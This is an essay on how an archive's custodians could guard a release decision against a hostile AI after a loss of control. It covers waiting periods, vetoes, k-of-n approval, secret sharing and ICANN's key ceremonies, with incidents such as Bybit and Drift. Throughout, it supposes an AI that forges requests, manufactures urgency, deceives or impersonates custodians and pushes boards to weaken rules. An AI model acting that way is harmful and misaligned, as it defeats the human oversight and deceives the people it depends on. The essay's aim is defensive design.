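Suppose earlier checks have left a 10 per cent chance that a request is forged. As before, a wrongful release does 20 units of harm and a wrongful refusal does 1. If the request is forged and nobody has noticed yet, each day of waiting has a 20 per cent chance of exposing the forgery. If the request is genuine, each day of waiting does the requester 0.02 units of harm. These figures are invented.

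Releasing at once has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20, or 2. Refusing has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1, or 0.9. If custodians wait *t* days and then release unless someone has exposed the request, the expected loss is:

2 × 0.8^*t* + 0.018*t*

The first term is the harm from forgeries that survive the wait, and the second is the harm that delay does to genuine requesters. The total is lowest, at 0.34, when the wait is about 14 days.

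Each day without an exposure is evidence that the request is genuine. It multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, so they rise from 9 to 1 at the start to more than 20 to 1 on the fourth day. Custodians who had to decide then would be right to release, but they do better to keep waiting if they can, because until the fourteenth day each extra day prevents more harm than it causes.

If each day of delay adds 0.1 to the loss instead, the best wait is seven days and the loss is 1.05, which is worse than refusing. Waiting and refusing are about equal when each day adds a little under 0.08. The table also includes the case where refusal is five times as harmful. Releasing at once has a loss of 2 in every row.

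| Cost of refusal | Cost of each day's delay | Best wait | Loss with that wait | Loss from refusing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 14 days | 0.34 | 0.9 | Wait |
| 1 | 0.1 | 7 days | 1.05 | 0.9 | Refuse |
| 5 | 0.1 | 7 days | 1.05 | 4.5 | Wait |
| 5 | 0.5 | None | 2 | 4.5 | Release at once |

A serious need doesn't by itself justify skipping the wait. In the third row, refusal would do great harm, but the harm builds slowly enough for custodians to spend a week looking for a forgery. Waiting fails when the harm builds quickly, and manufactured urgency imitates that situation. An AI that wants the archive opened can persuade custodians that they are in the last row instead of the first, without making the request look any less doubtful. An AI that wants the archive to stay shut can persuade them that they are in the second row.

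Before any request arrives, a board should therefore decide how long each kind must wait. If it allows a shorter wait for fast-growing needs, custodians should measure for themselves how fast the need is growing, for instance by checking how many days of fuel a hospital has left.

The formula also assumes that time would eventually expose every forgery. But no wait would expose some forgeries, such as requests from a hospital that the AI has really disabled. If a third of forgeries are like this, the best waiting period results in a loss of 0.97, which is slightly worse than refusing, even with a loss of only 0.02 per day of delay.

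A waiting period also won't expose a problem unless people can see what they are supposed to check. The fault in Compound's upgrade went unnoticed throughout its waiting period, and Beanstalk's depositors had a day to object to a program they couldn't read. An archive's board could assign two or three people to try to disprove each request, and let them see everything the custodians saw.

Custodians might also change their minds about an approval during the wait. But Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion fading over months, which is little evidence of what would happen in two weeks. The AI could also keep talking to the custodians throughout the wait.

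### Delays already in use

Pharmacies use time-delay safes against robbers, who are in a hurry. The safe starts a timer when someone enters the correct combination and opens only when the timer runs out. A bank's time lock, by contrast, stays shut during set hours. Blue Line's *Time delayed safes for securing narcotics now fully implemented in all community pharmacies* reports that Ontario required the safes in all of its more than 4,900 community pharmacies and prohibited any code or key that would bypass the delay.

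Robberies fell steeply in several places after pharmacies installed the safes. Toronto police had counted 10 pharmacy robberies by one point in 2024, down from 60 by the same point in 2023, according to Global News (2024). The pharmacy chain CVS told CBS News that it put the safes in 158 stores around Indianapolis in 2015 and that robberies there fell by 70 per cent within a year. In British Columbia, robberies fell from 36 in 2013/2014 to two in 2016/2017, according to Blue Line.

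The safes probably caused only part of the drop. British Columbia's rules also required cameras, motion sensors and warning signs, and robberies in Vancouver seem to have started falling a year before the rules took effect. On Vancouver Island, which had few pharmacy robberies to begin with, there was no detectable change. Authorities also tend to act when robberies are unusually common, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Still, large drops in so many places are hard to attribute to chance.

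In insauga's *New safes meant to prevent drug robberies won’t stop everyone*, a Mississauga pharmacist whose shop had been robbed twice in three days said a wait of five or ten minutes might not deter everyone. She said some robbers are already very anxious when they come in, and she feared the delay could put staff in more danger.

Robbers dislike waiting because someone may catch them in the shop. An AI that has sent a forged request doesn't run that risk, and it can have many other requests pending at the same time. The pharmacy figures are therefore poor evidence that a delay would deter an AI. An archive would have to rely on people discovering the forgery during the wait.

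Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* explains that when a phone is away from familiar places, such as home or work, anyone who wants to change the account password must pass a face or fingerprint check, wait an hour and pass a second check. The delay is meant to give the owner time to mark the phone as lost before a thief who knows the passcode can make critical changes. 9to5Mac reports that Apple now turns the feature on by default.

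In Apple's design, anyone who tries to turn off the protection away from a familiar place must first wait out the delay, so a thief can't avoid the delay by turning off the protection first. An archive's board could likewise require that any decision to shorten the waiting period take effect only after the existing period has passed. But Apple's delay normally doesn't apply in familiar places, and it may end early if the phone reaches one. This is convenient for the owner, but it also helps a thief who works in the same office. An archive that waived its waiting period for requests from the ministry's own building would similarly be trusting every person and machine inside it.

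Password managers use longer delays for a different purpose, to let relatives or colleagues into an account when the owner cannot help them. Bitwarden's *About Emergency Access* describes how an owner names a trusted contact in advance. When the contact asks for access, the owner gets an email and can approve or reject the request. If the owner does neither, the contact gets in when the wait ends. Bitwarden's *Add & Manage Trusted Emergency Contacts* gives a minimum wait of one day, and the owner can choose a different wait for each contact. Keeper Security's *Emergency Access* describes a competing product that allows a wait of up to three months.

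Treating silence as consent makes sense here because the feature is meant for emergencies in which the owner has died or is in a coma and can't answer. It would be dangerous for an archive, because an AI that could cut the telephone lines of everyone entitled to object could then get access by waiting out the period.

Under the opposite default, where silence means refusal, the AI can keep the archive shut by cutting the same communication lines. A board could instead count a day toward the waiting period only if somebody has confirmed in person that the people with a veto know about the request. Cutting their lines would then delay a release until a messenger got through, but it would not decide the outcome.

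### Vetoes that block recovery

Anyone who can veto a release can also obstruct recovery. Suppose five people each have a veto, and each has an independent 5 per cent risk of being deceived, the same as the officials in the line of succession. The AI then has a 23 per cent chance of deceiving at least one of them and so being able to stop every request.

One remedy is a veto that expires. If each day of delay does a genuine requester 0.02 units of harm, a seven-day pause does 0.14 units, compared with 1 for a refusal. In the waiting example, another seven days would also expose 79 per cent of the forgeries still undetected. However, if all five people could pause the same request in turn, they could add 35 days and do 0.7 units of harm, so each request should face only one pause.

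The other obvious remedy is to require a second person. With the same five people, the chance that the AI has at least two of them on its side is only 2.3 per cent. But a single engineer who has found out the truth may be unable to convince or reach anyone else before the wait ends.

| Veto rule | If the AI controls one person with a veto | If one honest person spots a forgery |
|---|---|---|
| One person, permanent | The AI can block every genuine request | The release stops |
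| One person, expires after a week | The AI can delay each genuine request by a week | There is a week to find proof that others will accept |
| Two people, permanent | The AI can do nothing without a second person | The release goes ahead unless a second person agrees |
| One person pauses for a week, two people stop | The AI can delay each genuine request by a week | There is a week to convince a second person |

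The last rule seems the best of the four. It gives a lone objector some power but not the final decision. It works less well in a fast emergency, because at a loss of 0.1 a day, the week's pause alone leads to a loss of 0.7, nearly as much as refusing.

Objectors, like requesters, should have to point to something custodians can check. If a veto needs no grounds, the AI can persuade someone to use it.

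### Handing over less

Custodians can also reduce the harm of a mistake by releasing less. If they hand over a copy, a forger can't destroy or alter the original. Suppose this lowers the harm of a wrongful release from 20 to 4, and a copy is as useful to a hospital as the original. With a 10 per cent chance of forgery, releasing the copy at once has an expected harm of 0.4. If delay causes harm of 0.02 a day, waiting a week reduces the expected harm to 0.21.

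The copy makes the most difference when the need is growing quickly. When the need grew by 0.1 a day and custodians were deciding whether to release the original, waiting was worse than refusing. With a copy, their best option is to release it immediately, because they lose 0.4 instead of the 0.9 they would lose by refusing.

Making the copies before the emergency would be safest. Copying means connecting the original to another machine, and custodians under pressure might connect it to a compromised one. A cost of 4 may also be too low for secret contents, because the AI can learn as much from a copy as from the original.

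Releasing a single component limits what the AI can study. If the odds are 9 to 1 that a request is genuine, a component is worth releasing at once when the harm it would do if the AI received it is less than nine times the good it would do if the hospital did. Custodians should therefore release repair manuals that could do 1 unit of harm and would do 0.25 units of good, a ratio of 4, but withhold chip designs that could do 15 units of harm and would do 0.5 units of good, a ratio of 30. As with a spending cap, they should also keep track of the total released, because components can be more dangerous together than separately.

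Some requesters don't need to take anything away. A hospital that suspects its drug pumps have been altered could bring a pump's memory chip to an isolated machine at the archive. Custodians would compare the chip with the known-good version and say only whether the two match. If the AI had sent the chip, it would learn very little from one answer. It could learn more by sending a hundred slightly altered chips to see which alterations the comparison missed, so custodians should limit the number of tries. They should also destroy or rebuild the machine after each visit, in case the chip was designed to attack it.

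Custodians could also release the contents in stages, starting with one hospital and continuing if its machines stay clean. This limits the first loss, but a successful trial wouldn't rule out a surviving AI. Gruetzemacher expects such an AI to keep quiet, which would let the trial succeed so that custodians would release the rest. Inspectors would have to look for something the AI couldn't hide by waiting, such as changes to the restored software.

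Staging also depends on being able to stop, and some things are beyond recall after the first stage.

| What custodians hand over | What they can still undo | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| A password or key | They can replace it | Anything someone opened before they did |
| Spare processors | They can ask for them back | Hidden tampering, unless they can detect it |
| Public software | There is little to undo | The AI knows which versions the rebuilders will use |
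| Private software | They can repair the flaws they know about | The AI may have found others |
| Private chip designs | Nothing | The AI has the designs |
| The archive's location | They can move the archive | The AI may follow the move |

Labels such as "read-only" can hide the fact that revoking access doesn't undo what someone has already seen. Bitwarden lets an owner choose whether a trusted contact can only view the account or also take it over. Even a contact who can only view it will still know any password they saw after losing access. Archive custodians should first release whatever they could most easily replace, even if something else would be more useful.

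### Exceptions that expire

A staged release needs a rule for ending it. *Permanent Emergency* describes an "exit problem" in emergency law, in which constitutions specify who can declare an emergency and how, but often leave its ending so vague that people can renew the emergency indefinitely.

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to limit the emergency powers that governments want after a terrorist attack. In the version he published in The American Prospect, a president could act alone for only a week or two while Congress considered the matter. The powers would then lapse unless a majority of both houses voted to continue them for two months. The next two-month extension would need 60 per cent of the votes, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. Ackerman said he was not committed to the exact numbers.

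Ackerman thought this "supermajoritarian escalator" would affect behaviour long before the powers ran out. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers carefully. Legislators who backed the first extension can oppose the third without looking weak. He also wanted opposition members to hold most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all the documents.

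An archive could not simply copy the escalator. When emergency powers lapse, a country returns to its ordinary laws, which is what Ackerman wanted, but if a release lapsed, hospitals would lose their supplies. If renewing a release required 80 per cent of a ten-member board, an AI could make it lapse by deceiving three members into voting against renewal.

The escalator would work better if it applied to exceptions to the waiting period instead of to the release itself. Suppose custodians may skip the waiting period for a week in an emergency. The board could extend that permission for a short time by a simple majority, then only by increasingly large ones. If a vote failed, hospitals could still ask for the contents, but they would have to wait 14 days again. An AI that wanted to keep extending the exception would have to persuade more board members each time.

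It might also let the exception lapse and then manufacture a new emergency, hoping to need only a simple majority again. Ackerman anticipated this tactic in politics, so under his plan the majority needed for a new emergency falls only gradually, on the same timetable by which it rose.

He conceded that the larger majorities might hold together if terrorists kept launching devastating attacks, and a hostile AI able to cause emergencies might do the same. His argument also assumes that the government will survive the attack and only needs restraining, which may not be true after a loss of control.

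### Release now and review later

Because doctors treating an unconscious patient can't wait for a vote, many medical record systems have a "break-the-glass" function that lets clinicians override the usual restrictions in an emergency. As *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes it, the clinician must justify the access, which the system logs automatically and someone reviews afterwards.

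Australia's national system, My Health Record, shows how such a function can come to be used outside its purpose. Patients can restrict who sees their records, and a clinician may override the restrictions to reduce a serious threat to someone's health or to the public. The Australian National Audit Office found that monthly use of the override rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, while the system was expanding to cover most of the population. The patient had set restrictions in only 8.2 per cent of cases, so in the rest there was nothing to override.

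The agency that ran the system asked organisations to explain every use. Some never replied, and some replies pointed to a possible breach of the law. The auditors found that nobody had reported any of these cases to the privacy regulator.

People used the override 6,557 times in 2022, according to *Handling of personal information* (2024), a report by the regulator OAIC. OAIC surveyed 300 medical clinics and pharmacies that had all used the override that year, and 272 replied at least in part. Of those that answered whether they had used it, 65 per cent said they had not. Fewer than 13 per cent reviewed their access logs, and over 63 per cent gave no reason that matched the law's emergency provision.

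Many of these people were probably careless or confused rather than dishonest. Some had the patient's consent and used the override anyway, and only 5 per cent of respondents gave no lawful reason. The override also remained rare in Australia, at about 0.1 per cent of all access in the auditors' figures. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves.

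An archive would make few enough releases for someone to examine every one, so it could avoid the worst of this neglect. The bigger problem is that a review can't undo a disclosure. A custodian who gives the AI a chip design may harm everyone who later depends on that chip, while a doctor who looks at the wrong record harms one patient. Review after the fact therefore works best for contents whose disclosure would do limited harm.

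### Making people answer for an exception

OAIC learned that its survey had prompted some clinics and pharmacies to review their own use of the override. The log already existed, but nobody had asked them about it. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, explains why it matters who is watching. She writes about central banks, which governments set up to control inflation and could also abolish or overrule. A government is held back by an "audience cost", the harm it suffers when people notice. For example, voters may turn against it or investors may move their money abroad.

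Voters can punish a government severely, but most can't follow the details of monetary policy and may punish a justified exception too. Specialists can recognise a justified exception but have less power. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, regularly missed its money supply targets and explained why to specialists, and its reputation did not suffer. Lohmann recommends combining several audiences that watch different things. In Germany, the regional governments paid little attention to inflation but fiercely defended their right to appoint members of the bank's council.

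An archive could require custodians who use an exception to explain themselves within a few days to a panel of doctors and engineers. The doctors could judge whether the need was real, and the engineers could inspect the machines that received the contents. A separate body could dismiss custodians, but only after hearing from the panel. The aim would be a penalty that custodians would risk to help dying patients but not to satisfy an impatient minister, though Obstfeld's model illustrates how hard it is to set a penalty correctly.

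The panel should also review refusals. If custodians can lose their jobs for a release but never for a refusal, they will learn to refuse, and the review would then make the archive more rigid than its rules require. The panel would also have to be hard for the AI to deceive. If the AI convinced the panel that a proper release had been a disaster, custodians might wrongly refuse the next hospital that needed one.

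No audience can punish the AI itself. The prospect of a review may make custodians and ministers more careful, but it won't deter a forger with no job or reputation to lose.

Lohmann has another idea that doesn't depend on punishment. German engineers use the word *Sollbruchstelle* for a part designed to break first under stress, so that the rest of the machine is spared and the repair is cheap. She thinks institutions should have such parts too, because nobody can foresee everything that will go wrong with an institution.

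For an archive, this could be a package of public software and repair manuals that custodians may hand over at once when they face a need the rules didn't foresee. If the AI had invented the need or threatened the custodians, it would get only material that was already public or that the board could replace. A hospital with a real emergency would at least have something to work with, but the package would not be enough if the hospital needed new processors made from the archive's private designs.

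## Dividing the decision among several custodians

Nobody can recall a private chip design once the AI has seen it, so a board has good reason to prevent custodians from releasing one alone. Under a k-of-n rule, at least k of an archive's n custodians must agree before release. With a three-of-five rule, the AI has to deceive three custodians, and a hospital can still get what it needs if the other two are dead, unreachable or mistaken.

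### Splitting a key

A board can write a rule that several custodians must agree and trust them to follow it, or it can use a lock that enforces the rule. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, one for each possible group of five, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

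Shamir replaces the padlocks with a calculation. Suppose a key encrypts the archive's contents, and the key is the number 5 (a real one would be far longer). For a three-of-five rule, the board picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and writes down the curve

*q*(*x*) = 5 + 3*x* + 2*x*²

keeping only the remainder after dividing each result by 11. The first custodian receives *q*(1), which is 10. The others receive *q*(2) to *q*(5), which are 8, 10, 5 and 4. Any three points determine the curve, so any three custodians can recover the key. The first three would calculate 3 × 10 − 3 × 8 + 10 = 16, which leaves a remainder of 5.

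Together, the first two custodians can calculate only 6 plus an unknown number from 0 to 10. Each value of that number gives a different key, and all are equally likely, so the two custodians know no more about the key than a stranger does. Even a hostile AI with unlimited computing power could learn nothing about the key from their two parts.

A three-of-five scheme still works if a fire destroys two parts, and the key stays secret even if a thief has two of the remaining three. But three deceived custodians will rebuild the key for the AI. The machine that combines the parts holds the whole key for a moment, so it has to be as trustworthy as the archive. Shamir mentions that a company could give its president three parts, enough to act alone. An archive should avoid that, since the AI would then need to deceive only the president.

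### What five custodians can achieve

Suppose the AI deceives each custodian with probability 0.2, and each custodian wrongly refuses a genuine request with probability 0.1. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least *k* of the five approve a forgery is then the sum, for every *j* from *k* to 5, of

C(5, *j*) × 0.2^*j* × 0.8^(5 − *j*)

where C(5, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from five. A similar sum gives the chance of refusing a genuine request.

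| Approvals needed | Wrongful release | Wrongful refusal | Likelihood ratio of an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One custodian alone | 20% | 10% | 4.5 |
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 0.05% | 3.8 |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.9% | 17 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 8.1% | 137 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 41% | 1,845 |

A three-of-five rule makes both wrongful release and wrongful refusal less likely than with a single custodian, which a stricter threshold for that custodian could not do. Requiring all five to agree almost eliminates wrongful release, but it turns away 40% of genuine requesters and lets the AI block any request by deceiving one custodian.

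In the running example, release needs a likelihood ratio above 80. Three approvals fall well short of that and four exceed it. So a simple majority may be too weak for an archive's most dangerous contents, although it looks like a natural compromise.

### When all five rely on the same source

Custodians are unlikely to make mistakes independently, since they may all depend on the same engineers, officials and news reports. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI controls a source all five rely on and uses it to deceive them all. Under the three-of-five rule, the chance of wrongful release rises from 5.8 to about 15 per cent. If all five must agree, the chance is still about 10 per cent, because the shared source deceives every custodian at once.

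In this situation, adding custodians cannot make up for their shared source. Even a hundred of them would together approve at least a tenth of forgeries, so an approval can never have a likelihood ratio above 10.

If each custodian has a different source, with the same 10 per cent risk that the AI controls it, the AI still has a 28 per cent chance of deceiving any one custodian, but it has to deceive each of them separately.

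| Approvals needed | Wrongful release with one shared source | Wrongful release with five separate sources |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 15.2% | 13.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| 5 of 5 | 10.0% | 0.2% |

Four custodians with separate sources let through about a quarter as many forgeries as five who share a source, and they refuse far fewer genuine requests. Separate information therefore matters more here than a fifth signature. It helps much less under the three-of-five rule, because an AI with a 28 per cent chance of deceiving each custodian will fairly often deceive three of them separately. Even four approvals from separate sources have a ratio of only about 39, so custodians would still have to check independently that the need is real, for example by visiting the hospital.

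A theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025 shows how a shared source of information can mislead several custodians at once. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) reports that the transaction carried valid signatures from three of the six people entitled to sign, and that the thieves took $1.46 billion. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, the thieves had tampered with the web page on which the signers reviewed transactions, so that it showed a routine transfer when the signers were approving something else.

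The signers could also have checked the details on separate hardware devices, but the devices gave no protection because the signers approved without checking them. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* concludes that requiring several signatures no longer guarantees security if an attacker can compromise the signers or what they see.

In April 2026 attackers took about $285 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency trading service that puts the loss at $295 million. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reports that they used phishing or misleading requests to get two of Drift's five approvers to sign harmful changes. Drift required only two approvals and had no waiting period. The signatures also had no expiry date, so the attackers could collect them early and use them when convenient. An archive's approvals should lapse after a few days and each apply to only one request.

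Splitting a key doesn't prevent this kind of shared failure either. Chainflip, a cryptocurrency exchange service, lost $12.6 million in November 2026. According to Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*, the company says a flaw in one software library let the attacker take parts of its keys from the machines that held them. Five custodians who keep their parts on the same model of device could lose them all in one attack.

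Taking people out of the decision does not help either. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) reports that when thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026, the exchange's own systems signed every transaction the attacker wrote. The wallets were built to pay out without a person's approval.

### Keeping the custodians' information separate

A board could start by placing custodians in different cities, where they can consult different engineers and visit different hospitals. One might receive requests by courier and another by radio. The board would have to trace each channel to its source, because the courier and the radio operator may both be passing on a bulletin from the same ministry.

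The board could also give custodians different jobs. One could meet the requester, one could inspect the failed machines and one could examine the equipment that will read the archive's contents. The AI would then have to fake three different things. But under an ordinary three-of-five rule, three other custodians could approve a request that the machine inspector had rejected. If the board makes the inspector's approval compulsory, the AI can stop every release by deceiving the inspector. A reasonable compromise would be to have two inspectors work separately and require approval from at least one of them.

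Custodians should vote before they talk to one another. Otherwise, if the AI deceives one of them, that custodian may persuade the rest in good faith. But under a complete ban on discussion, a custodian who finds a forged signature cannot warn the others.

One solution is a sealed vote followed by an exchange of findings. Custodians who voted for release could withdraw their approval, but those who voted against could not switch until the request had gone through a new round of checks. This lets an honest custodian warn the others without letting a deceived one talk anybody into a release. The AI could still exploit the exchange to cause a refusal, for example by planting a false sign of forgery. That risk might be acceptable for an archive where wrongful release would be far worse than wrongful refusal.

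### Whether needing several people deters an AI

Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater of RAND are more hopeful about human custodians than the AI-box games might suggest. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, they hypothesise that even an AI far more intelligent than people has to work within the limits of physics and computation. If those limits block its other routes, it has to rely on persuading people, which may fail and may expose it. Requiring several people to authorise an action, or splitting a secret among them, makes persuasion harder still.

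Detection would add to the protection in the example. Suppose the AI approaches the custodians one at a time under a three-of-five rule and stops when it has three approvals. It has a 20 per cent chance of deceiving each one, and each custodian it fails to deceive has a 50 per cent chance of raising an alarm that halts the release. The AI then has only a 2.5 per cent chance of getting three approvals before an alarm, and a 91 per cent chance of setting one off. With a single custodian, its chance of success would be 20 per cent.

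A failed attempt could also reveal to responders that the AI still exists. That might deter an AI that depends on people believing it is gone, but it would matter much less to one that responders already know about and cannot reach.

Critics agree that requiring more people should help, but say no one has shown that it can reliably make an AI's chance of success tiny. They point out that human attackers have already defeated many of the safeguards these proposals rely on. They also argue that designing, testing and repeatedly re-evaluating the safeguards could take years, which would be too slow if AI abilities improved suddenly.

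The first objection is strong. No experiment described so far has tested an AI against several trained custodians who must agree, and the 2.5 per cent figure depends on the custodians judging independently. If the AI controls a source they all trust, none of them sees through the request or raises an alarm. None of Bybit's three signers stopped the transaction.

The objection about time applies less to an archive than to a country's infrastructure. A board could recruit five custodians and split a key within months, though finding truly separate sources would take longer. The board would have to finish before a loss of control, because afterwards it could not be sure who was helping it choose.

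### The key ceremonies for the internet's root

The internet's domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, has used a k-of-n rule for more than a decade. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. Trust in those signatures ultimately depends on one key for the root, the top level of the system. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps that key in secure devices at two sites, in California and Virginia.

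IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* (2025), issued by the part of ICANN that operates the key, requires three of seven volunteers called Crypto Officers to activate a device. They must come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN or to Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. *Trusted Community Representative Roles* explains that each officer brings a physical key that opens a safe deposit box holding credentials for the ceremony. The officers also watch the ceremony and report back to the wider internet community.

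The root key ceremonies take place about four times a year. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) describes a detailed script, a live broadcast, and outside witnesses who can interrupt if they have concerns. Staff may depart from the script if witnesses see the departure and someone explains it. The design is mainly meant to prevent undetected access, because the operators can replace the root key if they know someone has accessed it.

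An archive couldn't replace a chip design that the AI had copied, so it should require more custodians to agree. If custodians make mistakes independently and at the rates in the example, a three-of-seven rule would refuse almost no genuine requests but would let through about 15 per cent of forgeries.

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in California, the lock on a safe accepted the combination, but the bolt stayed in place. Staff had to consider whether someone had misremembered the combination, and whether forcing the safe would set off its defences. *Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020) says that staff told everyone affected, then discussed the proposed repair with the community representatives. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, and the ceremony took place four days late.

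The pandemic was harder to deal with, because the officers could not travel. ICANN had spread them around the world so that they could not easily conspire, and Davies calls this dispersal "basically your worst enemy" when recovering from such a threat. The sites' design already allowed an emergency ceremony with fewer officers than usual, but nobody had properly defined what would trigger one.

ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) listed four options in order of preference and specified who could decide to move from each to the next.

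| Option | Who could abandon it for the next | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the ceremony as planned | The president of PTI, the ICANN affiliate that runs the ceremonies | If it seemed unlikely to go ahead on schedule |
| Use only participants based in the United States | The president of ICANN | If it could not happen by 8 May |
| Use only staff near Los Angeles, with the officers taking part remotely | ICANN's board | If it could not happen by 19 June |
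| Stop signing the root, at the risk of widespread outages | – | – |

ICANN used the third option on 23 April. Four of the seven officers each sent their credentials to a different staff member. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* says that only seven people attended in person. They produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody would have to travel again that year, but planned to release them three months at a time as usual.

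The arrangement gave up much of the protection the k-of-n rule was meant to provide, because everyone who held a credential on the day worked for the same organisation. When IANA raised the idea in March, Myasoedov (2020) objected on a public mailing list that using the credentials without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the model. In place of the lost protection, ICANN let the officers follow by video and interrupt, had an outside auditor supervise, and let the public watch.

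The ceremonies seem to have recovered. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) records one in August 2026, and the current policy still requires three outside officers.

An archive can learn most from how ICANN changed its rules in this episode. ICANN wrote down the fallbacks before choosing one, assigned the more drastic steps to more senior people, and consulted the officers and the auditor. It also left non-essential tasks out of the altered ceremony. An archive's board could do all of this before any emergency, including defining triggers, which ICANN had to add in a hurry.

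The outcome is weak evidence that such a change would be safe against a hostile AI. Nobody had caused the pandemic to get at the root key, and ICANN could trust its video calls. An AI that could ground aircraft might deliberately trigger a similar fallback, and would then have to deceive the staff of one organisation instead of people from several. It might also imitate absent custodians on video calls. An archive's fallback should therefore keep custodians from different organisations, even if it uses fewer of them or waits longer. The stored signatures carried a risk like that of Drift's unexpired approvals, although each covered only a fixed period and ICANN kept them secure.

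### Replacing custodians

Under a three-of-five rule, the archive becomes unusable if three custodians die and nobody can replace them. But whoever can appoint three custodians can also open the archive. If one director makes all the appointments and the AI can deceive that director with probability 0.2, deceiving the director is easier than deceiving three of the five custodians. New custodians should come from a list drawn up before the emergency, and each appointment should require at least as many votes from the existing custodians as a release does.

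Drift's council shows why replacing many people at once is risky. Rekt's *Drift Protocol* reports that, shortly before the theft, Drift replaced four of its five approvers and cut the required approvals from three to two. BlockSec says the change invalidated the signatures the attacker had already collected, but within days the attacker had enough new ones. BlockSec suggests that approvers expect more administrative requests during a handover and so may sign a false one more readily. An archive could replace one custodian at a time and approve no releases until the newcomer had finished training.

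A departing custodian may also keep a copy of a key part. Shamir's method lets the board issue new parts for the same key by drawing a new curve, and old parts can't be combined with new ones to rebuild the key. But three old parts from the same issue still can, so if three former custodians might have kept theirs, the board has to change the key itself.

The root key's operators treat personnel changes as formal events. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) lists replacing the person who controls a safe among its administrative ceremonies. ICANN appointed eight new community representatives from four continents in November 2025, according to NicNames' *Strengthening Root DNSSEC* (2025).

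Davies reports that when two earlier representatives resigned, ICANN had their safe deposit boxes drilled open. The operators could therefore obtain the credentials without the holders, though witnesses and audits would have stopped them from doing so secretly. With a mathematically split key, operators could not bypass the holders by opening a box. This would give an archive stronger protection against a corrupt operator, but the archive could lose its contents forever if too many parts of the key disappeared.

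### Who may amend the rules

The power to amend a rule can be as dangerous as the power to release. If an archive needs four of five custodians to agree to a release but a bare majority of its board can lower that number to two, the AI will try to persuade the board. In the example with independent mistakes, that amendment would raise the chance of wrongful release from 0.7 to 26 per cent. The AI could argue for it without mentioning a release, for instance by saying, quite reasonably, that two custodians are ill and the archive needs a more practical rule.

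Any amendment that makes release easier should therefore need at least as much agreement as the release itself, from people with separate sources of information. It should also take effect only after a waiting period and should not apply to pending requests. After the theft, Drift's *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026) announced waiting periods for sensitive changes, and dedicated devices and monitoring for its approvers.

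A board that discovers an attack may want to make release harder at once, because doing so looks safer. But an AI that wants the archive to stay shut could encourage the board to require all five approvals, which in the example would turn away 41 per cent of genuine requesters. Emergency restrictions should expire after a few weeks unless the board votes to renew them, so that a frightened board cannot lock the hospitals out indefinitely.
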